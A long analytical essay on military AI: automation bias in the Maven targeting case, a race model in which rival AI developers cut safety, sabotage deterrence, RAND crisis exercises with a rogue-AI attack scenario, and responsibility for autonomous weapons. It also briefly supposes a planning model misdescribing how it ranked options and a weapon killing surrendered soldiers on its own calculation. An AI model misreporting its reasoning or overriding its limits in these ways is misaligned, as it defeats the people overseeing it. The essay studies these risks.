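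The officials also said some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which summarises the Bloomberg report, adds that the department had cut the staff who work on protecting civilians. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

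Former military officials told the news site Semafor in March that humans, not AI, were to blame. They are probably right about the bad data, and nothing in the reporting shows that software chose the school by itself. But that does little to defend how the staff used Maven. If people stop checking because they think a machine checks for them, the machine is still part of the cause, even though they are at fault.

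### Chinese ideas about command

Chinese military writers describe modern war as progressing from mechanised to "informatised" to "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI is used throughout intelligence, command and weapons. China's 2019 defence white paper stated that war was evolving towards informatised warfare and that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. In his 2022 report to the Communist Party congress, Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities.

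Militaries want AI in large part because it could improve command. China last fought a major war in 1979, and its military press has complained for years about the "five incapables", meaning that some officers cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Software that drafts plans could help such officers. It could also let senior leaders watch their subordinates more closely, which suits an army that answers to the Communist Party.

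Elsa Kania, an American researcher who reads Chinese military writings in the original, reported in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that some Chinese strategists expected combat to become too fast for people to follow, so that they would have to leave more decisions to machines. Chinese officers had also taken an interest in AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion of the board game Go in 2016, as a sign that AI could help with command. Such texts are good evidence of ambition but weak evidence of what Chinese headquarters now use. The Chinese Communist Party also has strong reasons to keep people in charge of the largest decisions.

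### How approval loses its force

De facto delegation, where human approval no longer changes the outcome, can happen without any official breaking a rule or even noticing. It can result from the choice of options, the speed of the work, or the consequences of saying no.

A president never sees every possible plan. Suppose software drafts forty courses of action, ranks them by how quickly they destroy an enemy's missiles, and passes on the top three. A plan to wait a week and negotiate may never reach the president, because it scores badly on the measure someone chose. Human staffs also filter options, sometimes for worse reasons, but a president can ask a general what he left out and why. A language model will answer that question too, though its answer may not describe how the plans were actually ranked.

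Speed makes this worse, because weak options often improve when people argue about them. In October 1962 John F. Kennedy's advisers debated the Soviet missiles in Cuba for most of a week, and several who had favoured an air strike at the start came to support a blockade. A staff with today's tools could have given Kennedy a finished strike plan on the first afternoon, which would have counted as decision advantage by the usual measure.

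In combat, there can be almost no time to check a machine's advice. The Patriot is an American air-defence system that automatically tracks aircraft and missiles and can also fire automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing both of its crew, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes how an error in an automated aid began a series of human and machine failures, which the habit of defaulting to automatic settings made easier. British investigators found that the software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The soldiers were free to hold fire, but they had little chance of discovering the error in that time.

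A Patriot crew that thinks a missile is coming can't take more time to decide. The school at Minab couldn't move, so the haste there was a human choice, which software made feasible. According to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg, the administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault shortened the time for finalising targets.

In a hypothetical case, an officer reviews strike recommendations for eight hours, and the rules require her approval for each one. One recommendation in twenty is wrong. A proper check takes four minutes and always catches an error. When recommendations arrive too fast for her to check them all, she checks as many as she can, chosen at random, and approves the rest without looking.

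| Recommendations in the shift | Average time for each | Share she can check | Wrong recommendations she approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 4 minutes | 100% | 0 of 6 |
| 300 | 96 seconds | 40% | 9 of 15 |
| 1,000 | 29 seconds | 12% | 44 of 50 |

The rule, the officer and the software's error rate are the same in every row. Her approval determines what gets bombed when there are 120 recommendations, but when there are 1,000, the software's recommendation determines it in 88% of cases. Checking all 1,000 would take nine officers.

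Real systems can produce recommendations faster than this. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, whose agency analyses American satellite imagery, said in March 2026 that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware. If all 20 members of a cell like the one in Scarlet Dragon did nothing but review them, each recommendation would get 72 seconds of one person's time. But 1,000 an hour is Maven's capacity, and American forces struck only about 42 targets an hour even on the first day in Iran.

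An officer may also risk more blame for refusing advice than for following it. If she rejects a recommendation to strike a launcher and the launcher later sinks a ship, the log will show that the software found it and that she chose not to strike. If she approves a bad recommendation, she can share the blame with the software, its makers and whoever supplied the data. But some officers may feel safer doing nothing, since research cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) shows that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action.

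Whether officers defer to the software depends largely on what their superiors reward. In his strategy, Hegseth told the department's AI office to measure the use and impact of AI systems and to base their future funding mainly on the results. He also threatened a budget review for exercises that make no meaningful use of AI. Neither measure obliges anyone to accept a given recommendation, but an officer who keeps overruling the software under such a policy will probably have to explain herself more often than one who doesn't.

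### What experiments show about automation bias

Researchers have studied automation bias for much longer in medicine and aviation than in the armed forces. In the largest military-themed experiment, published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They completed five practice rounds, then ten real ones in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to decide.

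After each answer, most participants received a recommendation and could change their minds. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had finished testing and training, and whether the advice was right. A control group received no advice.

People changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, how often they switched depended on how much they already knew about AI. With other factors held constant, those with the least background switched 20% of the time, those in the middle 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it and that more knowledge corrects this. People who had got every practice round right also switched less often (18%) than those who had got none right (over 25%).

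The experiment is decent evidence about who takes a machine's advice, but weaker evidence about bias, because people should change a wrong answer after good advice. The differences are fairly small, and no participant had a commander waiting or a ship under attack.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had been to university. The comparison covered only the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer. The cadets changed their answer to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, compared with 9.0% for the survey group. In the rounds where the advice was wrong, the predicted rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for other differences.

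The cadets seemed no better at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make distrust a bigger problem than overtrust. That figure is doubtful because the count seems to include rounds where the person was right from the start and the AI agreed, and keeping a right answer isn't distrust. With 702 people, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there should be about 1,560 rounds with AI advice in total, close to the paper's count of 1,592.

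However, distrust of automated systems can kill people. Kahn and colleagues note that when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected its output.

Neither experiment tested the kind of error that officials described at Minab. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, where people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, where they fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Staff who took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the intelligence was sound would have made an error of omission. The design could detect only errors of commission, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, because participants always received advice before they could correct an answer. The experiments also did not test language models, so participants saw a bare recommendation without several fluent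 paragraphs arguing for it.

### Whether training and design can keep approval real

Defenders of these tools reasonably reply that officers have more time to judge data when software gathers it, and that training can teach them when to doubt it. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour. Kahn and colleagues think their results show that military education can reduce automation bias, and the gap between cadets and civilians is large enough to take seriously.

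The cause of the gap is less clear. The cadets took the test three years after the civilians and were better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52%. The statistical model adjusts for that difference in skill, but it can't separate the effect of training from the effect of the sort of person who gets into West Point. Once the model accounted for which group a person belonged to, knowledge of AI had no significant effect on following wrong advice. That result doesn't fit well with the idea that lessons about AI protected the cadets. Kahn and colleagues say that they can't prove the cause.

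Training for Maven's users is also short. The U.S. Army planned a standard eight-hour course for operators, according to its *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*. The Army's first week of instruction for trainers ended on 27 February 2026, the day before the war began. Hegseth's strategy calls for new AI models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release, so an officer who has learned where one model goes wrong may soon be working with another.

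Design can help if it makes people check the evidence themselves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found the best designs prompt users to check the output independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A targeting screen could show the date of the newest image before the recommendation and ask the officer to record what she sees in the image. After Minab, Palantir built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. These tools may well catch errors that people miss, but they also give staff another automated system to rely on.

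The most direct remedy is to cap the number of recommendations an officer reviews per shift. In the invented example, a cap of 120 would restore the officer's control without new technology. A command could also test whether its officers catch bad recommendations before approving them. Airport security agencies insert pictures of fake weapons into luggage scans to see how many their screeners miss, and a headquarters could do the same with false targets, as long as it removed them before anyone fired. A cap would sacrifice some of the speed for which the armed forces bought the software, and commanders will be least willing to accept that in a crisis.

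More accurate AI may not solve the problem either, because people see less reason to check a system that has been consistently right. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

Training works best where people make the same kind of decision often and soon learn whether they were right. Participants in the aircraft experiments got immediate feedback during practice, and a targeting officer sees at least some results within hours. A head of government may decide on a war or a blockade once or twice in a career, and may not know for years whether the advice was good.

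## Why fear of a rival speeds development

A defence ministry that worries about officers deferring to software could field the software more slowly, but officials usually answer that a rival would not slow down with them. Each side can have good reasons for this answer, and both can still end up worse off.

### The security dilemma

A state faces a security dilemma when its efforts to protect itself make other states feel less safe. The others arm in response, and the first state ends up more threatened than before. The American political scientist Robert Jervis set out this logic in 1978 and emphasised the role of uncertainty. A government that can't tell whether a rival's new weapon is for attack or defence tends to assume it is for attack. It may decide that fighting now is safer than facing a stronger rival later.

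A rival's progress in AI is unusually hard to judge from outside. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images, but Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection she wrote with colleagues that AI progress happens in code, datasets and private computing clusters. Much of it also belongs to companies whose plans may differ from their government's. If China builds a huge data centre, American analysts can measure the building and its power supply, but they can't see whether engineers are training a model for hospitals or for planning wars, and one general model might do both.

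### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put this pressure into a short mathematical model. They had in mind research teams competing to build the first powerful AI, but the teams can also stand for states. The rules are:

- There are n teams. Each has a capability c, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
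- A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. When e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

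The spread of capability, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team gains little by skimping on safety when μ is large, but the teams take almost no precautions when it is close to zero.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. If all n teams choose the same safety level, s, each wins with probability 1/n. One team now considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

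Cutting safety by ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team, because its AI works with probability s. Losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut makes its AI less likely to work by ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n.

The team keeps cutting while the gain exceeds the cost, and stops where the two are equal:

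se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne)

Safety can't exceed 1, so each team chooses the smaller of 1 and μ/(ne). This is the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give, and the chance of disaster is 1 − s. They also solved the cases where each team knows its own capability and where everyone knows everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these results:

| Race | Safety level, capabilities unknown | Chance of disaster, capabilities unknown | Chance of disaster, each team knows its own | Chance of disaster, all teams know all |
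|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Additional rivals and greater hostility reduce safety here, as expected. Less obviously, so does knowledge of the teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead without losing it, so a close race is the most dangerous.

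In the model, teams reduce safety gradually. If two hostile teams both start at full safety, one can lower its level to 0.99 and raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 51%. The other then lowers its own level in response. By the time both reach 0.5, each still has a 50% chance of winning, but the chance of disaster has risen to 50%.

### Where states differ from the model's teams

In the model, everything depends on who finishes first. That is doubtful for states, since a lead in general AI may not be decisive. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, describes AI competition as partly a marathon, in which countries accumulate the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. If coming second is tolerable, e is lower and the pressure to neglect safety is weaker.

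Jackson also thinks that good risk management can give a country an advantage, whereas in the model precautions only slow a team down. An armed force can't make much use of a planning system that its commanders don't trust, and a fault that testers find early usually does less harm than one that appears in a war.

Real governments also make many decisions over many years. Unlike the teams, they can watch each other, bargain, and punish a rival that breaks a deal. They can also steal or sabotage a rival's work.

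Other assumptions probably make the model too optimistic. It assumes the teams know exactly how much danger each cut adds, but a real leader may believe the danger is close to zero. It also leaves out enmity above 1, where a government would prefer a disaster to its rival's success. Finally, a state is rarely one team. Several American companies compete with one another as well as with China, so the right value of n may be closer to five than to two, though there is presumably less enmity among the American companies.

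The percentages are therefore not a forecast, but there is some evidence that competition pushes in the direction the model predicts. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who contributed to the Kreps and colleagues collection, reports that companies sometimes used to hold back finished AI models for many months, but that by 2025 outside testing typically took days or weeks. He accepts that better procedures explain part of the change. He also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did.

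### The Pentagon's case for speed

In the Department of War's AI strategy of January 2026, Pete Hegseth openly accepted more risk in exchange for speed. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and "therefore speed wins". The department had to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He told officials to treat trade-offs about risk "as if we were at war", and he listed testing and certification among the areas where obstacles were holding up new systems.

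Hegseth claimed that one risk outweighs the other but did not estimate either in the published text, so readers can't check the claim. The strategy covers fielding military AI and never mentions general AI. That makes his position easier to defend, because a commander can withdraw a faulty logistics tool, and the harm it does may be small compared with the harm of going without it. The argument weakens as systems become more capable and mistakes become harder to undo. Hegseth did not say at what level of capability the balance of risks would change.

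By September the argument had shifted to whether to slow down at all. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay on 12 September calling for AI models' capabilities to improve more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed the idea. On 23 September, hours before Xi Jinping was due to arrive in the United States, Cameron Stanley rejected the idea on the Pentagon's behalf. MeriTalk quoted him as saying, "Unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach."

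The race model supports Stanley's objection to unilateral restraint. Suppose one of two bitter rivals returns to full safety while the other stays at 0.5. The careful side's chance of winning drops from one in two to one in eight, and the risk of disaster falls only from 50% to about 44%. If both sides return to full safety, each wins half the time and the risk disappears. On the day Stanley spoke, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development, which would presumably bind only Americans. But Sanders had also urged Trump and Xi to negotiate a pause together, and the objection to unilateral restraint doesn't apply to a joint pause.

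### Budgets, suppliers and targets at home

Some of the pressure for speed would remain even if China stopped competing. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields large numbers of drones and other uncrewed systems, had $225 million in fiscal year 2026. Senator Joni Ernst told a hearing in May that the Pentagon had asked for about $55 billion for 2027, more than 240 times as much, The Cipher Brief reported. Congress decides how much the group gets, and most of the systems the group would buy are far from general AI. Still, a budget that large would give contractors, programme offices and congressional districts a stake in keeping it.

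Officials at the hearing also gave reasons that had little to do with a race for better models. Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, wanted autonomous systems to find mines in the Strait of Hormuz, a need that arose from the war with Iran. He also mentioned China, and in a budget hearing it is hard to tell which threat prompted the request and which was added to support it.

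Suppliers also add to the pressure. Michael said American AI developers would have spent hundreds of billions of dollars within the next couple of years, and companies that spend so much need large customers. Suppliers also compete on the terms of use they offer. When Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for every lawful purpose, Michael could point to Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which had agreed. A supplier that insists on more caution than its competitors may lose the business without making anyone more cautious.

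Commercial interests don't always favour winning the race, though. Senator Elissa Slotkin asked why the government was letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to China if winning mattered so much. Michael replied that the White House hoped selling chips two versions behind the best would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and discourage China from building its own chip industry. He put the American lead at six to twelve months. The strategy may be sound, but it doesn't fit well with the view that every month of that lead is precious.

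Adoption targets create pressure to hurry from inside the department. Hegseth's strategy gave every military department, combatant command and defence agency 30 days to pick at least three AI projects to follow its seven flagship projects. The AI office was to rank the new projects by speed and impact and report each month to the deputy secretary. An officer whose project is near the bottom of that list has a good reason to hurry, whatever China does. An agreement with China could reduce the fear of a rival without changing the ranking.

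### Doubts that China is racing

It isn't clear that China is racing the United States to build general AI. In the collection from Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND suggests that Chinese leaders might prefer China to be a "fast follower". They would let the Americans do the expensive early work, obtain the results by espionage, and trust China to put the technology to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control a general AI built by a private company.

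Mueller offers this as a possibility and does not claim to know Chinese policy. Some of what Michael told the senators fits it. He said Chinese developers were "distilling" American models (training a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one) and removing the safeguards. If he is right, faster American development gives China better models to copy, and a rushed American system could reappear in China with even fewer precautions.

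A common argument is that a country can copy and race at the same time, and that a follower six months behind can still be dangerous. American officials can't verify what Chinese laboratories intend. That uncertainty would produce a race even if China had no plan to run one, which makes the security dilemma hard to escape. Mueller thinks leaders' beliefs about general AI matter more for stability than how close anyone is to building it.

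### Whether a faster race would be safer

James Fearon disputes the belief that losing would be a catastrophe. He expects nuclear deterrence to survive general AI, so he sees no case for panic or costly racing. In the model, weakening that belief lowers e, and halving e raises two bitter rivals from a safety level of 0.5 to full safety.

He also argues that the most extreme version of this fear undermines the case for racing. If general AI gave its owner godlike powers, no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with it. Someone might still prefer their own government to a rival's, and I suspect most defence officials would, but that is a far less comforting reason to hurry than the usual appeal to national security.

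Kreps accepts that racing has dangers but thinks the worst of them come before general AI arrives. She expects a long period of uncertainty in which governments misjudge each other's progress, as the United States and the Soviet Union misjudged each other between 1945 and 1962 in their crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She therefore favors developing general AI quickly and openly. Governments could publish test results and let others track their computing power and energy use. General AI could later help rivals simulate a crisis and see how the other side might interpret a blockade or a sanction.

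Brundage disagrees because he thinks speed itself causes the accidents. He fears a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other and escalate before any leader understands what has happened. He also fears that a state might attack because it believes a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons.

Openness is harder to judge because Kreps expects it to calm rivals, while in the Armstrong model knowledge of capabilities raises the risk of disaster. The two claims concern different dangers. If China learned that it was only slightly behind, it might be less likely to start a war by mistake but more likely to skip a safety test. Reliable information about a rival's precautions would help with both problems. Kreps admits that a state could lose by opening up while its rival stays secret.

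Brundage proposes shared safety standards, with inspectors to check compliance. A handful of companies make the most advanced chips, and large training runs need conspicuous buildings and a lot of electricity, so inspectors could account for most of a country's computing power and look for the rest. He concedes that they probably couldn't tell from outside signs alone whether a data centre is doing military or civilian work. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" that makes military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for example by using special hardware. That might make inspection less intrusive if armed forces were willing to mark their systems this way.

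### Deterring a rival's project by threatening sabotage

A state can also try to hold its rival back. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their version of this strategy Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. As Delaney summarises the reasoning in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, great powers will fear for their survival if a rival alone develops superintelligence, so they will stop it by force, with cyberattacks on its data centres or strikes on its computing and energy infrastructure. A government that expects such an attack has less reason to race.

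*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion article in Time, calls for stronger American cyberattack capabilities and closer surveillance of rival AI programmes.

This surveillance may be the weakest part of the plan. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states will find it harder to observe each other's progress than the plan's supporters admit. A state will not sabotage a secret project it has failed to detect, and it may attack an ordinary project that it mistakes for a threat.

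*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* lists further objections to threatening to attack a rival's AI development. The threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious threshold at which to attack. And a state that reached superintelligence before the attack could block it, which gives both sides another reason to hurry.

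The point about hundreds of targets applies more strongly to missile strikes than to hacking. Mueller notes that some attacks on AI projects would cost so little that even a poor chance of success might not deter an attacker. Such sabotage might only delay a project, though, and preparing it creates another security dilemma. To be ready to disable a Chinese data centre, American hackers would probably have to break into it beforehand. If Chinese engineers found them there, they couldn't tell whether the break-in was a precaution or the start of an attack.

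Shared dangers may offer a better basis for restraint. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of mathematical games. When the games include risks that build up over time, such as misuse or misalignment, the two sides may have reason to cooperate on keeping dangerous AI from spreading.

### RAND's Rideout strategy

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (April 2026), Frelinger and Mueller propose worrying less about who gets to general AI first. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means surviving it before responding, so that a president doesn't have to launch on the first warning. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry able to survive disruption, and to develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled forces as they change. Their aim is to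 avoid disaster on the way to general AI and keep the country's options open, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

Resilience would reduce the fear behind the race without a treaty or Chinese consent, but it is expensive. Mueller warned in his earlier paper that a state pays for most such defences in advance, and that an attacker can pick whichever weak point remains. China might also see American countermeasures as a threat. Resilience would not by itself stop a company from skipping tests to beat its competitors.

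### What players did in RAND's exercises

RAND runs "Day After AGI" exercises to study how officials and analysts would reason under this pressure. Players act as the president's senior security advisers in an invented crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario. Players first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had approved a $200 billion programme to reach general AI within 12 months. Then an American company claimed to have already achieved it and asked for government help.

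Players who thought the first state to reach general AI would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive measures, even ones that would require bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China. All the players had the same facts, so they disagreed largely because they held different beliefs about what reaching general AI first would bring. Many players also wanted the government to be able to check for itself whether a claim to have built general AI was true.

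*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario in which a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows at first who is responsible. Players said that if China was responsible, the attack was an act of war, and the United States should move to forestall Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. They could not do both, and uncertainty about further attacks pushed them towards the more aggressive options.

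The exercises were discussions of about two hours among small groups of Americans. Only 17 of the 50 players in the second scenario were current or former officials. Nobody played China, so the exercises can't show how Beijing would have responded. Some players looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

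## Who answers for a decision made by a machine?

RAND's players stood in for officials who, in a real crisis, could lose their jobs over bad advice, and many of whom Congress could question under oath. Military command is also an office held by a person whom others can order, question, dismiss and put on trial. Software has no job to lose, and a committee could not punish it for giving false answers. Governments therefore have a reason to withhold strategic authority from AI even if its decisions are good.

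### Command responsibility

Under the law of armed conflict, a commander can be guilty of crimes that she neither committed nor ordered. In 1945 an American military commission convicted the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita because he had failed to control troops who massacred civilians in the Philippines. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, now sets out the rule in detail. Among other things, a court has to find that:

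- the commander had effective control over forces that committed a crime
- she knew about the crime, or should have known in the circumstances
- she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it or to bring the culprits to justice.

Ministers and other civilian superiors face a looser test. They are liable only if they knew about the crime or consciously ignored information that clearly pointed to it. Unlike Britain, the United States has not joined the court, but its military law recognises a similar principle.

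Command responsibility assumes that a subordinate has committed a crime, which normally requires a guilty mind. A commander who doesn't bother to read reports that one of her platoons is shooting prisoners can be liable, because she should have known. If the unread reports instead describe an autonomous weapon attacking soldiers who have surrendered, she has no subordinate's crime to answer for, because software can't commit one. Prosecutors would have to show that she committed a crime herself, which under the Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge, so the same carelessness may be harder to punish. National law can fill part of this gap. American military law, for example, punishes negligent dereliction of duty, but that offence doesn't cover the president or the defense secretary.

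Command responsibility concerns how armed forces fight, but a war can be a disastrous mistake even if every soldier in it obeys the law. Starting a war illegally can be the crime of aggression, which applies only to people who can direct a state's political or military action. The International Criminal Court can't try British or American leaders for aggression unless the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto, refers the case. Britain's highest court held in 2006 that aggression was not a crime in English law. A British or American leader who wrongly starts a war is therefore much more likely to answer to voters, legislators or an inquiry than to a criminal court.

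### Whether a leader may delegate war to a machine

The US Constitution divides war powers between the president and Congress, and it lets voters remove a president through elections and Congress do so through impeachment. When a president sends forces into hostilities without a declaration of war, the War Powers Resolution requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours and explain why.

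US presidents have often delegated decisions about using force. Dwight Eisenhower gave seven military officials authority to launch nuclear weapons, and later presidents have let the armed forces conduct offensive cyber operations without presidential approval, according to UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*. Ashley Deeks, the professor in the title, thinks a state that lets an autonomous system start hostilities may in effect be delegating that decision to a machine. One of her examples is a cyber system that responds to an attack on a military base by triggering code already planted in the attacker's networks, causing physical damage. Officials might see such a system as a defence and not consider whether they had delegated a decision to it.

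Deeks worries that such delegations, even to a human, can weaken civilian command, produce actions the president didn't intend, and hide who really decided. She wants Congress to require strong oversight by law.

American law doesn't clearly settle whether a president may delegate decisions to a machine. A general statute lets the president delegate functions to department heads and other Senate-confirmed officials, and software is neither. But the same statute preserves any inherent power to delegate that the president already had, and a president would probably rely on that power in wartime.

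A president could also claim to have delegated nothing, because a human set the conditions and the machine only detects when they are met. This argument is fairly convincing if the condition is that a missile is heading for a particular ship, but much less so if it is that a rival is about to attack, because someone or something then has to judge the rival's intentions. On RealClearDefense in October 2026, Sue Ghosh Stricklett asked a related question about what must happen if an autonomous agent chooses a solution that needs permission nobody has granted.

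In Britain, civil servants routinely use ministers' powers in the ministers' names. The courts accepted this in the *Carltona* case of 1943, partly because the minister still answers to Parliament for what the civil servants do. Parliament extended the idea to machines in a 1998 act, which lets a computer make decisions about social security benefits if an official is responsible for its operation. Parliament has passed no equivalent for war, although a government might claim that the royal prerogative makes one unnecessary.

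British ministers sometimes answer for events they didn't control. Lord Carrington resigned as foreign secretary in 1982 after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands. The Chilcot inquiry into the Iraq war questioned Tony Blair in public in 2010 and 2011. It could ask what he had believed in 2003 and compare his answers with the documents, though it couldn't punish him.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

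The best-known philosophical argument that nobody can fairly answer for a machine's decisions comes from Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has made no targeting error. It may, for example, have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Had a human done this, prosecutors would charge that person with a war crime. Sparrow's argument has five premises:

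1. A war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The designers aren't responsible if they disclosed the weapon's limits, or if it learned to behave in ways they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander isn't responsible if the weapon really chose its own target.
4. The weapon isn't responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. There is no other plausible candidate.

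He concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

Sparrow defends the first premise partly as a matter of respect. Grieving relatives are entitled to know who decided to kill and why, and an army that can't tell them has treated its enemies like vermin. He adds that nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying who is responsible.

His fourth premise depends on what punishment is. A court could order engineers to dismantle a robot, but Sparrow thinks punishment requires suffering of a kind that would move us to sympathy or remorse if the robot proved innocent. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. The objection would not apply to a machine that could suffer in this way, but sending such a machine to war would raise the same moral concerns as sending a soldier.

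The third premise is the most disputed. Sparrow accepts that an officer who orders artillery fire answers for shells that land in the wrong place, and that existing autonomous weapons are similar enough for the same rule to apply. He thinks the comparison fails once a weapon makes its own choices, and compares such a weapon to a child soldier instead. A child can choose whom to shoot, so the commander doesn't fully control what happens, yet the child is too young to bear full responsibility.

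Sparrow thinks requiring a human to approve each attack would help for a while, but combat is becoming too fast for human approval, and an enemy can jam the link between the weapon and its supervisor. He also describes a pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe. If the computer is wrong and the pilot fires, it isn't obvious that the pilot is to blame.

### From a weapon to a campaign

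A general who relies on a planning system is in much the same position as that pilot. Suppose the system recommends bombing a rival's power stations for six weeks, but its summary doesn't mention that hospitals will lose electricity. The general approves the plan, and thousands of patients die.

More people helped produce this decision than the one in Sparrow's case. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) divides them into developers, users, and the "integrators" who connect the two groups and fit the system into a political and military organisation. An integrator might have chosen the data feeds or set the length of the summaries. Developers, users and integrators could each truthfully say that someone else made the choice that mattered.

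But a campaign usually gives its commander time to reconsider. By the third day, she can read reports from the hospitals and stop the bombing. If she carries on, that is her own decision, however the plan began. The gap in responsibility is therefore narrower for a long campaign than for a single missile, provided someone is watching the results. It is widest when the decision to start a war is made within minutes, because nobody can reverse it later.

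*AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a later podcast with Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke, applies Sparrow's concerns to higher command. The three discuss the argument that machines are much more likely to make strategic decisions than to decide whether to kill a particular person. If that is right, the harder cases will come from headquarters software, which attracts much less protest than armed robots.

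### Replies to the argument

One reply is that whoever deploys the system should answer for it. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the robots do. Sparrow had considered blaming the commander, but thought it unfair to punish someone for actions she couldn't control. That objection is weaker if she agreed to take responsibility and was free to refuse the post.

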